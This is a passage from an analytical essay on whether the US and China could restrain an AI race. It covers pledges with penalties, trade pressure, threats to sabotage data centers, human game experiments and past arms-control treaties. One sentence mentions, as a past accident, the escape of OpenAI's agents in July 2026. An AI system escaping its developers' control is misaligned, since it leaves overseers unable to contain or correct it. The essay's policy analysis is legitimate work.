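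This estimate helps show how much of the followers' progress is copied, which the published lags don't reveal. Suppose an American law halved the speed of American labs. An independent rival 6.5 months behind, working at the normal American speed, would catch up after 13 months. If the rival would be 13.5 months behind on its own research and closes the rest of the gap by copying, it would need about 27 months, because it must first do the work it used to copy. A rival with fewer chips would probably need longer.

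The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. If it gave up three quarters of it, it would still have about four times as much as China. It would lose less of its lead in capability than the size of the cut suggests, ChinaTalk explains, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

How much of its lead a country gives up also depends on the type of law. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. A compulsory delay before release would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. The law a country could pass alone with the least harm to its competitive position is therefore a restraint on deployment, which does less to prevent accidents during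 development.

### Pledges with agreed penalties

Companies in different countries can sign a pledge that no single government could impose, if they also accept a penalty for breaking it. Han and colleagues tested this idea by simulating a race between two developers, who decide each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost 1 per round, and a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the developers split a market worth 4 according to their speeds. The first to complete the equivalent of about 100 rounds at normal speed wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that has skipped precautions may then have a disaster and lose everything it gained.

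The developers belong to a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate their best responses, and who occasionally try something new. The paper's formulas give three ranges when there are no pledges or penalties.

| Chance of disaster for a developer that skips precautions | What developers come to do | What would pay developers best as a group |
|---|---|---|
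| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skipping them |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Taking them |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Taking them |

By our calculation, the game in the middle range is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67 percent and a stag hunt above that. Between 67 and 78 percent, developers could keep taking precautions if they trusted each other, but a population that learns by copying tends to become reckless.

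Han and colleagues then let the two developers commit to precautions before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both make it. Some developers commit and keep their word, some commit and cheat, and others refuse and race openly. A few take precautions without committing. The developers that keep their word follow claim (b), restraint if the others restrain. They take precautions only when the other developer has also committed, and race against those that refuse.

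In one version, the developers themselves punish cheats. Punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer, but it also slows the punisher. If the punisher's speed falls from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still moves faster than the cheat, but if it falls to zero, the cheat gets ahead.

When developers lose little by punishing others, those that race openly dominate where the danger is low, those that commit and punish dominate in the lower part of the middle range, and careful developers that need no pledge dominate above that. When punishing others loses them a lot, the pattern is similar, but more developers behave recklessly in the middle range and some cheats survive.

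The simulations also compare pledges with a system that punishes everyone who skips precautions, whether they pledged or not. If punishers lose little by punishing, this system suppresses risk-taking even where the danger is low enough that all developers would gain from it. If punishers lose a lot, developers still skip precautions across much of the middle range of danger. The voluntary pledge does better in both cases. Developers can refuse it when the danger is low, and when the danger is higher they gain no advantage over signatories by refusing, because the signatories race against them.

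A developer that keeps its word but leaves the punishing to others benefits from enforcement without contributing to it, which gives every developer a reason to do the same. Results are similar in another version, where an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows the cheats without burdening the other developers. A weaker penalty, which slows a cheat only to the speed of a careful developer, helps less in the middle range. Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs to later work, so these runs show what enforcement achieves when those costs are ignored.

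One weakness of a pledge is that the most reckless developer can refuse to sign. In the simulation, signatories protect themselves by racing against developers that refuse, which works because a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If a disaster harmed everyone, a developer that refused to sign would also endanger the signatories, and racing against it might increase the danger. The results therefore fit ordinary product failures better than catastrophes. They may also understate the need for enforcement, since Han and colleagues note that the range in which developers are careful without a pledge disappears as the number of competitors grows.

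### Trade pressure

No court can fine a superpower, so governments must find penalties they can impose themselves. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement.

The terms China would accept depend on how well it expects to do without an agreement. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, as in the RAND example, and a race reduces each side's payoff by 1. Suppose also that the United States would win an all-out race 70 percent of the time, or 90 percent if it sharply restricted China's supply of technology.

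| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Race with throttling | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Agreement that makes China second for certain | 10 | 2 |
| Agreement that gives the United States an 80 percent chance of coming first | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Agreement that gives each an even chance | 6 | 6 |

Salib and Goldstein say that without throttling, China would rather race than be certain of coming second. The United States would rather race than accept even chances of coming first. Both would prefer an agreement that gives the United States an 80 percent chance to racing, so a bargain exists even without a threat. Throttling shifts the terms in America's favor but doesn't enlarge the joint gain from an agreement, which comes from avoiding what both countries would lose by racing.

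The threat is most useful if China holds out for better terms or overestimates its chances in a race. In this example, the threat even makes permanent second place slightly better for China than racing. But a government that saw second place as a danger to its survival would value it at much less than 2 and still refuse.

NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, objects that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to block their enforcement. Throttling partly avoids this problem because the United States can stop its own exports without winning a case. After Trump decided to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) suggested that the United States could sell a limited number at a time and use each shipment as leverage. After a breach, China would lose the next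 shipment, and nobody would need to recover the chips already delivered.

China can impose penalties too. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets, and GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war made Trump back down. A US threat to punish a breach is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the United States as much as China, especially when the breach is small or disputed.

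The leverage may not last, although Huawei expected in 2025 that it would not match the H200 until late 2027, according to Phillips-Robins. Chip controls were not discussed at the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency to get them lifted as it pursues self-sufficiency. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that export restrictions work for a while but encourage other suppliers, who tend to stay in business afterward. It cites a Chinese model released in June that may rival Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips.

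Using the penalty also weakens it. The political scientist Michael McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that China would have less to lose from actions such as invading Taiwan if it did not depend on trade. A cutoff meant to punish one breach could therefore leave the United States with less to threaten after the next. This favors a partial cut that China could end by returning to the agreement.

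### Threats of sabotage

A government could instead threaten to sabotage a rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Any state that bids aggressively for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centers. States would have little reason to start a bid they could not finish. The penalty also comes before the race ends, so a state cannot escape it by winning.

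The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 subtitled "Plan A," makes a similar threat part of an agreement. In it, the United States and China move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centers that each side can audit, and they raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China could gain from this because it is losing the race and the agreement would enforce a tie. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country cheating with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

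If one side breaks the agreement, the other can destroy the violator's computing power, but only if it accepts losing its own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discusses this "mutually assured compute destruction" in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The threat to destroy both sides' chips after a breach deters only if the rival believes the victim would carry it out. In the RAND example, a country that holds back while its rival accelerates can still expect a payoff of 3.4. If having no advanced AI is worth 0, that country would be worse off destroying the chips, and the rival knows it. But if coming second is worth −6 instead of 2, because the loser fears domination, the restrained country expects −2.2 and would be better off destroying them. An unpunished breach is worth 4.2 to the cheat and mutual restraint is worth 2, so the threat deters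 if it would succeed more than about 52 percent of the time. It is therefore believable only from governments that dread a rival's victory.

A state that could wreck its rival's project without losing its own would have a more believable threat, but it might carry out that threat even against a rival that kept the agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), describes roughly this outcome in its basic game. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Sabotage in this game is another way to compete, and it deters nothing because a state that cooperated would be sabotaged anyway.

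Root adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes to the model, and each makes the competition more intense and less stable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, the prospect of later rounds could sustain restraint. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

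MAIM also needs a clear red line. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, and a state may not know which training run its rival considers a bid for dominance. If the line is vague, a state can cross it by accident, or its rival can attack too early. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the parallel with nuclear deterrence holds. Plan A has a related gap. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan describes in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's chips but has almost no procedure for making decisions together. Two governments that disagreed about when to raise the ceiling could each accuse the other of a breach.

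Sabotage could also escalate. A state that has lost a data center may retaliate against a different kind of target, and one that expects an attack may strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on a ladder of responses, build data centers away from cities and make their projects more transparent, so that rivals do not attack because of a misunderstanding. These measures would reduce the danger, but they depend on much of the cooperation that the threat was supposed to replace. Not everyone wants to spell out the responses, either. When Jeremie Harris was asked about preparing bombs for rogue data centers, in Shapira's interview with the founders of Gladstone AI, he replied that some things don't have to be said.

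### Reassurance from the country in the lead

The possibility of a preventive attack gives a leading state its own reason for restraint. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine what the United States could do by itself. They use "restraint" to mean showing that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. This is a form of deployment restraint and is narrower than slowing down.

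Patell and Guest argue that the United States would offer such assurances for its own benefit, since a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. Some Americans may see the assurances as a concession to adversaries, but the country would give up only the option of destroying a rival's sovereignty.

In the model, a rival decides whether to attack before the leader's AI is ready. Attacking means suffering the damage of a war, but waiting risks something worse if the leader turns out to be aggressive. If that outcome would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival attacks when it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the leader will use its AI aggressively.

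A leader therefore does not need to reassure its rivals completely. A rival may also doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, or that the United States will get it. If it puts each of those chances at 50 percent, and the chance that the United States would then abuse its power at 30 percent, the combined chance is 7.5 percent and the rival does not attack. If it becomes sure that the United States will get the advantage, the combined chance rises to 30 percent and the rival goes to war. A leader thus has more reason to reassure its rivals as its lead grows, but reassuring them also becomes harder.

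A promise alone is weak because an aggressive government would make it too, and break it once it was strong enough. Spending money to prove good intentions has the same defect. An aggressive government would gladly spend it, since avoiding an early war is worth even more to it than to a peaceful one. In the model, a promise reassures the rival if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. The promise then works even if the rival assumes the leader is aggressive, because even an aggressive government would have an interest in keeping it. Damage to the leader's reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, since voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary and other countries might no longer be able to punish the winner.

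Patell and Guest suggest that the United States put something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose the deposit if it breaks its word. AI chips are a good candidate. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Such a deposit might also secure an agreement to pace AI development. But the chips would have to be worth an enormous amount to outweigh the value of world domination, and a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might take them back, though it would at least have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

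A stronger signal would make aggression physically difficult. The United States could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that shut down if they enter another country's airspace. It could also connect important military systems to a switch that disables them if they detect an American first strike. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could fool or remove these controls, and that no secret weapons or AI systems lacked them. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

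More ordinary measures include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Some of these could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons may lead rivals to think the weapons are coming. None would stop a determined president. But in the example above, a law on first strikes would make waiting better than war if it lowered a rival's estimate of the danger from 12 percent to 8 percent.

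## Experiments and exercises with human players

These calculations all assume that a party restrains itself when doing so is in its interest. Researchers can test this by paying people to play similar games. Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change, where people also have to hold back now to avoid a disaster that would harm everyone.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it, with a probability they knew from the start. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so nobody got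 any of it back.

Ten groups played at each of three probabilities. The payoffs in the table are our calculations.

| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Expected payoff if everyone gives €20 | Expected payoff if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 percent the players were in a deadlock, since all of them did better if nobody gave, so the failures there do not show that people cooperate badly. At 50 percent they had nothing to gain by succeeding. Only the 90 percent game tests whether people restrain themselves when restraint benefits them. In that game, if the other five players have given €100 between them, giving your €20 leaves you with €20 for certain, while giving nothing leaves you with €4 on average. Half the groups still failed, though only narrowly.

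Failing narrowly left players worse off than doing nothing. In a group that stopped at €114, the average player had given €19 and could expect to keep about €2. An agreement that slows most AI developers but doesn't prevent one from causing a disaster could hurt its members in the same way, because they would give up profits and still suffer the disaster.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

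Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group needed to contribute. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) varied how precisely players knew this amount, in an experiment with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

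In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range, and the computer picked the threshold from it after they had bought their chips. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | What one more chip saves its buyer, near the top of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
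|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With the three wider ranges, all but one of the thirty groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it.

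In every version, each player would have finished with at least €30 if the group had bought enough chips to be safe, and with €16 if nobody had bought any, so claim (a), that everyone prefers mutual restraint, always holds. Claim (b), that each prefers to restrain if the others do, depends on how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents that come back. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149 chips, one more saves you €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only a twentieth, which is worth 75 cents to you, so you keep your money, and everyone else reasons the same way. By the paper's formula, claim (b) stops holding when the range exceeds 15.8 chips, and cooperation did collapse between ranges of 10 and 20.

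Uncertainty about the size of the disaster doesn't have this effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the last chip needed to reach a known threshold would still save €15 on average. Barrett and Dannenberg report that earlier experiments support this.

All the players were students at the same university, yet nearly all of them kept their pledges in one version of the game and fewer than a fifth did in another. Broken pledges may therefore reflect the game more than the players' character.

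Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could cause a catastrophe, so AI developers are probably in a game like the ones with wide ranges. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad for a developer as one more step in capability is good. Then, as in the simple threshold model, the step is worth taking at any risk below 10 percent. If everyone knows which step is dangerous, the developer stops before it. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next twenty steps, the next step carries only a 5 percent risk, and the developer takes it. Each safe step raises the risk of the next, but the risk reaches 10 percent only after ten steps, by which time the developer has run a 50 percent chance of disaster.

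Evidence about where the danger begins may therefore encourage restraint more than evidence that an AI disaster would be terrible. Without evidence about where the danger begins, an agreement needs penalties. In the poker-chip game, if the danger could begin anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, a fine of just over 20 cents for each missing chip would make cooperation stable. If the range is 100 to 200, the fine would have to exceed 80 cents.

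### Warnings that arrive partway through

AI developers may learn more about the danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such information helps people cooperate. Their 240 participants played a game much like Milinski's, in which a group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the groups that had been given only the range learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

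Only the more precise warning helped, and not reliably. The incentives may explain both results. By our calculation, six self-interested players who all expected one another to cooperate would give about $125 after the precise warning, leaving a 31 percent chance of disaster. After the vaguer warning they would give about $99, leaving a 79 percent chance. With no warning they would give about $11 and almost certainly fail to prevent disaster.

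The warning could also come too late. Players could give at most $120 in total in the last five rounds, so a group that had given nothing before then had an even chance of failing whatever it did. Developers may learn of a danger from an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but not how much further they can safely go.

In their review of earlier experiments, Hurlstone and colleagues note that people still cooperate more when they face an unknown threshold than when they believe there isn't one.

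### Which equilibrium people reach

When restraint is the best response to restraint, people still have to trust each other enough to choose it. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data from eight stag hunt experiments with 970 participants and 18 sets of payoffs. "Stag" corresponds to restraint and "hare" to racing. The players could not talk beforehand.

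The best predictor of players' choices was the highest chance of the other player choosing hare at which stag was still the better bet. For restraint, this threshold is 54 percent in Carlsmith's example, but only 20 percent in Grace's stag hunt and in the RAND example with a shared cost of 2. By the eighth round, players were 46 percentage points more likely to choose stag in games where the threshold was above 50 percent. In games where it was lower, results varied widely, from groups where everyone chose stag to groups where nobody did.

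Players' choices also depended on how much they lost by deserting a partner or being deserted. One unit here is the difference in a player's payoff between both choosing stag and both choosing hare. When a player stood to lose one unit more by deserting a cooperative partner, the chance of choosing stag was about 41 percentage points higher by the eighth round. When a player stood to lose one unit more by being deserted, it was about 18 points lower. Both effects were less than half as large in the first round, before people had experience of the game. For AI, this suggests that reducing what a developer gains by racing alone may encourage restraint more than protecting the developer that is left behind, though a one-unit change may be harder to achieve in one than in the other.

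Attitudes to risk made no clear difference. But when Dal Bó and colleagues had people play sixteen stag hunts at once, the players chose stag less often in games where it was still the better choice for someone moderately unsure that the other player would choose it too, so even changing the experiment's setting can alter the result.

### Whether talking helps

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness found that players in a version of the stag hunt coordinated very well when they sent a message and then chose an action, while players who couldn't communicate mostly failed. The experiment tested the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that promises to cooperate should mean little even in this game, and the argument proved too pessimistic. Applied to AI, his reasoning is that a developer that intends to race does better if its rival restrains, so it would make the same promise of restraint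 as an honest developer.

Messages can work even when few people send them. In an experiment by Blume and co-authors, a small charge for messages sharply reduced their use, but players could still reach the better outcome about as often as when messages were free.

The kind of communication people need in order to cooperate depends on the game. Charness, Feri and colleagues found that restricted messages were quite effective in a stag hunt played on a network. In a harder game, where the best joint outcome was not an equilibrium, restricted messages had little effect but free conversation worked very well. Public statements by AI executives in favor of slowing down resemble the restricted messages. Such statements may be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, but probably not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

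Talking can also help people share the burden. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which the software made three players in each group give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Once everyone was free to choose, the players who had kept their money still gave much less. When everyone could announce pledges, these richer players offered to make up the difference, and many more groups avoided disaster. This result fits the race models in which a leader has to offer a laggard an inducement.

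In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), messages about mood and prospects helped cooperative players keep giving after their group had fallen behind, but committed free riders ignored the messages. The paper recommends building on existing goodwill instead of trying to persuade skeptics. This advice is less useful in an AI race, where a single skeptic with enough computing power can cause a disaster.

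### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired about 340 people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

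We calculated what a player could expect from a race of average length, nine rounds, by making the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Confidence in a Safe rival needed to prefer always Safe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | No level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

When the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, a player needs almost no trust to prefer always playing safe to always taking the risk, but people chose Unsafe as often at 90 percent as at 60. This does little to support the idea, common to most of the models, that greater danger brings restraint.

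The players may have had a better reason to choose Unsafe than the table suggests. Someone who chose it once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would win the whole prize with at most a 10 percent chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. A player can therefore gain from a small breach even when large ones would leave them worse off. The 10 percent version is also a weak comparison for the 60 percent version, because the experimenters added it later and drew more than two thirds of its players from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent version.

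The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for each player's first move. The experimenters had not planned either analysis in advance, and neither can prove cause and effect.

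In the experiment, as in the pledge simulations by Han and colleagues, a setback ruined only the company that had taken risks, so we can learn little from it about a shared disaster.

Language models can play such races thousands of times at little cost, as they do in *Humans Are More Diverse*, but their play is weaker evidence about people than human play is. A model has no money to lose, and it was trained on texts that explain how these games are supposed to go. Copies of one model also share tendencies, so a thousand runs are not equivalent to a thousand independent people, and a small change in the instructions can change the behavior of every copy.

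### Teams, representatives and experts

The players in these experiments were mostly students or paid online participants, and they played for small sums in a single session. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but a larger prize might make them more reckless, and a game played for £2 cannot show which effect would be stronger. Most players also did not have to answer to anyone, whereas chief executives answer to investors and presidents answer to voters.

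In Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, players voted for someone to play the collective-risk game on their behalf. They tended to elect selfish players, who gave little and left fairer representatives to make up nearly all of the shortfall. This can work if someone is willing to contribute more than a fair share, but two selfish negotiators may fail to reach an agreement.

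Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments but closer to real institutions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the United States, China and big technology companies. Each turn, they divide their resources between AI projects and choose policies, some in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

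Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

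This is striking because many players already worried about AI risk, and some spent the game urging others to take safety seriously. But the rules gave each team victory conditions, and games lasted less than five hours on average. Players had nothing to protect after the last turn, as in any race with a known end.

The evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few exact counts. Their reports are better evidence of how informed people can talk themselves into racing than of how often real governments would.

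Some teams agreed to pause before anyone had built the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators decided how safe the resulting AI was, so the games cannot confirm that a pause works. They do suggest that timing affects whether people will accept one. Restraint in deployment usually requires less sacrifice than restraint in development, but in this game a team won by deploying the final system, and players who were willing to stop before it existed would not give it up once they had it.

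## Past agreements, and why AI capability is harder to limit

Real governments have sometimes kept agreements better than the teams in *Intelligence Rising* did. They have limited battleships, nuclear tests and industrial chemicals for years at a time, though they have also secretly broken limits they signed. The limits they kept had advantages that a limit on AI capability mostly lacks.

### Four agreements

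In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap battleships, build almost no new ones for ten years and keep their fleets in fixed proportions. Each saved a great deal of money without falling further behind the others. The treaty had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that shipyards usually built these ships in the open and took years to finish them, so spies and newspapers could reveal a breach in time for the others to respond. The limits held until the mid-1930s, when Japan withdrew. By then the navies had moved much of their competition to cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

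The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The three governments kept their arsenals while reducing the radioactive fallout that alarmed their citizens. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up debris from an atmospheric test thousands of kilometers away. Underground tests were harder to detect because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year at suspicious sites and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three, so the treaty did not cover underground tests. All three countries then moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China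 until 1980.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the great powers accepted the lack of checks partly because they thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. They had nuclear weapons and expected to lose little by giving up biological ones. Inspections might also have exposed the trade secrets of civilian laboratories.

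The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it cut its use alone. Claim (c), that a party prefers to restrain whatever the others do, was therefore true for at least one large country. The parties also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, and richer countries paid poorer ones to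 switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and production of the main chemicals fell by about 99 percent.

Scientists can check compliance by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The breach lasted for years but only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

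These cases suggest four conditions that help a limit last:

- The other parties can see a breach in time to respond.
- No single breach decides the contest.
- Inspectors can separate the limited activity from ordinary business.
- A party that loses ground to a cheat can regain it.

| What the agreement limits | Visible in time | No decisive breach | Separable | Lost ground recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
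| Battleships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes, for nuclear powers | No | Partly |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes, with a delay | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

Four agreements are a small sample, and states have also given up technologies without any treaty. They abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them had failed. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb the physicist Edward Teller wanted.

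The historical record probably understates such restraint. A weapon that nobody built leaves few traces, and people who find them may assume that the weapon could never have worked. But restraint can be hard to distinguish from lack of interest. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive and dangerous and could do little that other aircraft could not. Many abandoned projects were also years away from any benefit, whereas each step in AI gives a company something to sell.

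### Why states refuse inspections

Two states that limit their weapons equally can keep the same balance of power at lower cost, yet states seldom agree to such limits. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such inspections because they could also reveal where a base is weak or how few shells it has left. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing the state to attack, and often no arrangement does both.

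In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches for it. Suppose the two have a total value of 10 to share. A conflict, meaning a war or an arms race, would leave the watching state with 6 and the other with 3. If the other state arms successfully, it gets 9. Each attempt costs it 0.1, and both states value the next period 10 percent less than the current one. The model's formulas then give these limits:

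| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed if there are no inspections | Most that conflict can be worth to the watching state if there are inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 6.5 |
| 15% | 75% | 6.2 |

Without inspections, the watching state must rely on spies and satellites. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but inspectors also learn where to strike, which can raise the value of conflict to the watching state above 6. If that value rises too far, no deal can satisfy both sides. A technology that a cheating state can develop quickly is therefore difficult to limit, because the watching state needs to see more and there is less that the other state can safely reveal.

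Iraq faced this problem before the 2003 war. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, but proving this would have required opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security to inspectors. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam obstructed the inspections, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

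Negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem by changing what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited visits. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman credit this change and a Soviet reassessment of the risks with making the treaty possible.

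An AI data center poses the same problem in a severe form. An inspector who examines a training run closely enough to confirm it is permitted may also learn how to copy it. The same building may hold customers' secrets or run military software. Companies have as much reason as governments to worry about what inspectors might learn, because much of their commercial value lies in their methods.

### Technologies with civilian uses

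Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who look at how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors checking an agreement need to see more if the two versions look alike, and they learn more that has nothing to do with the agreement if the technology is widely used.

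| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognize | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: agreements that satellites could check | Warships: agreements that spies could check |
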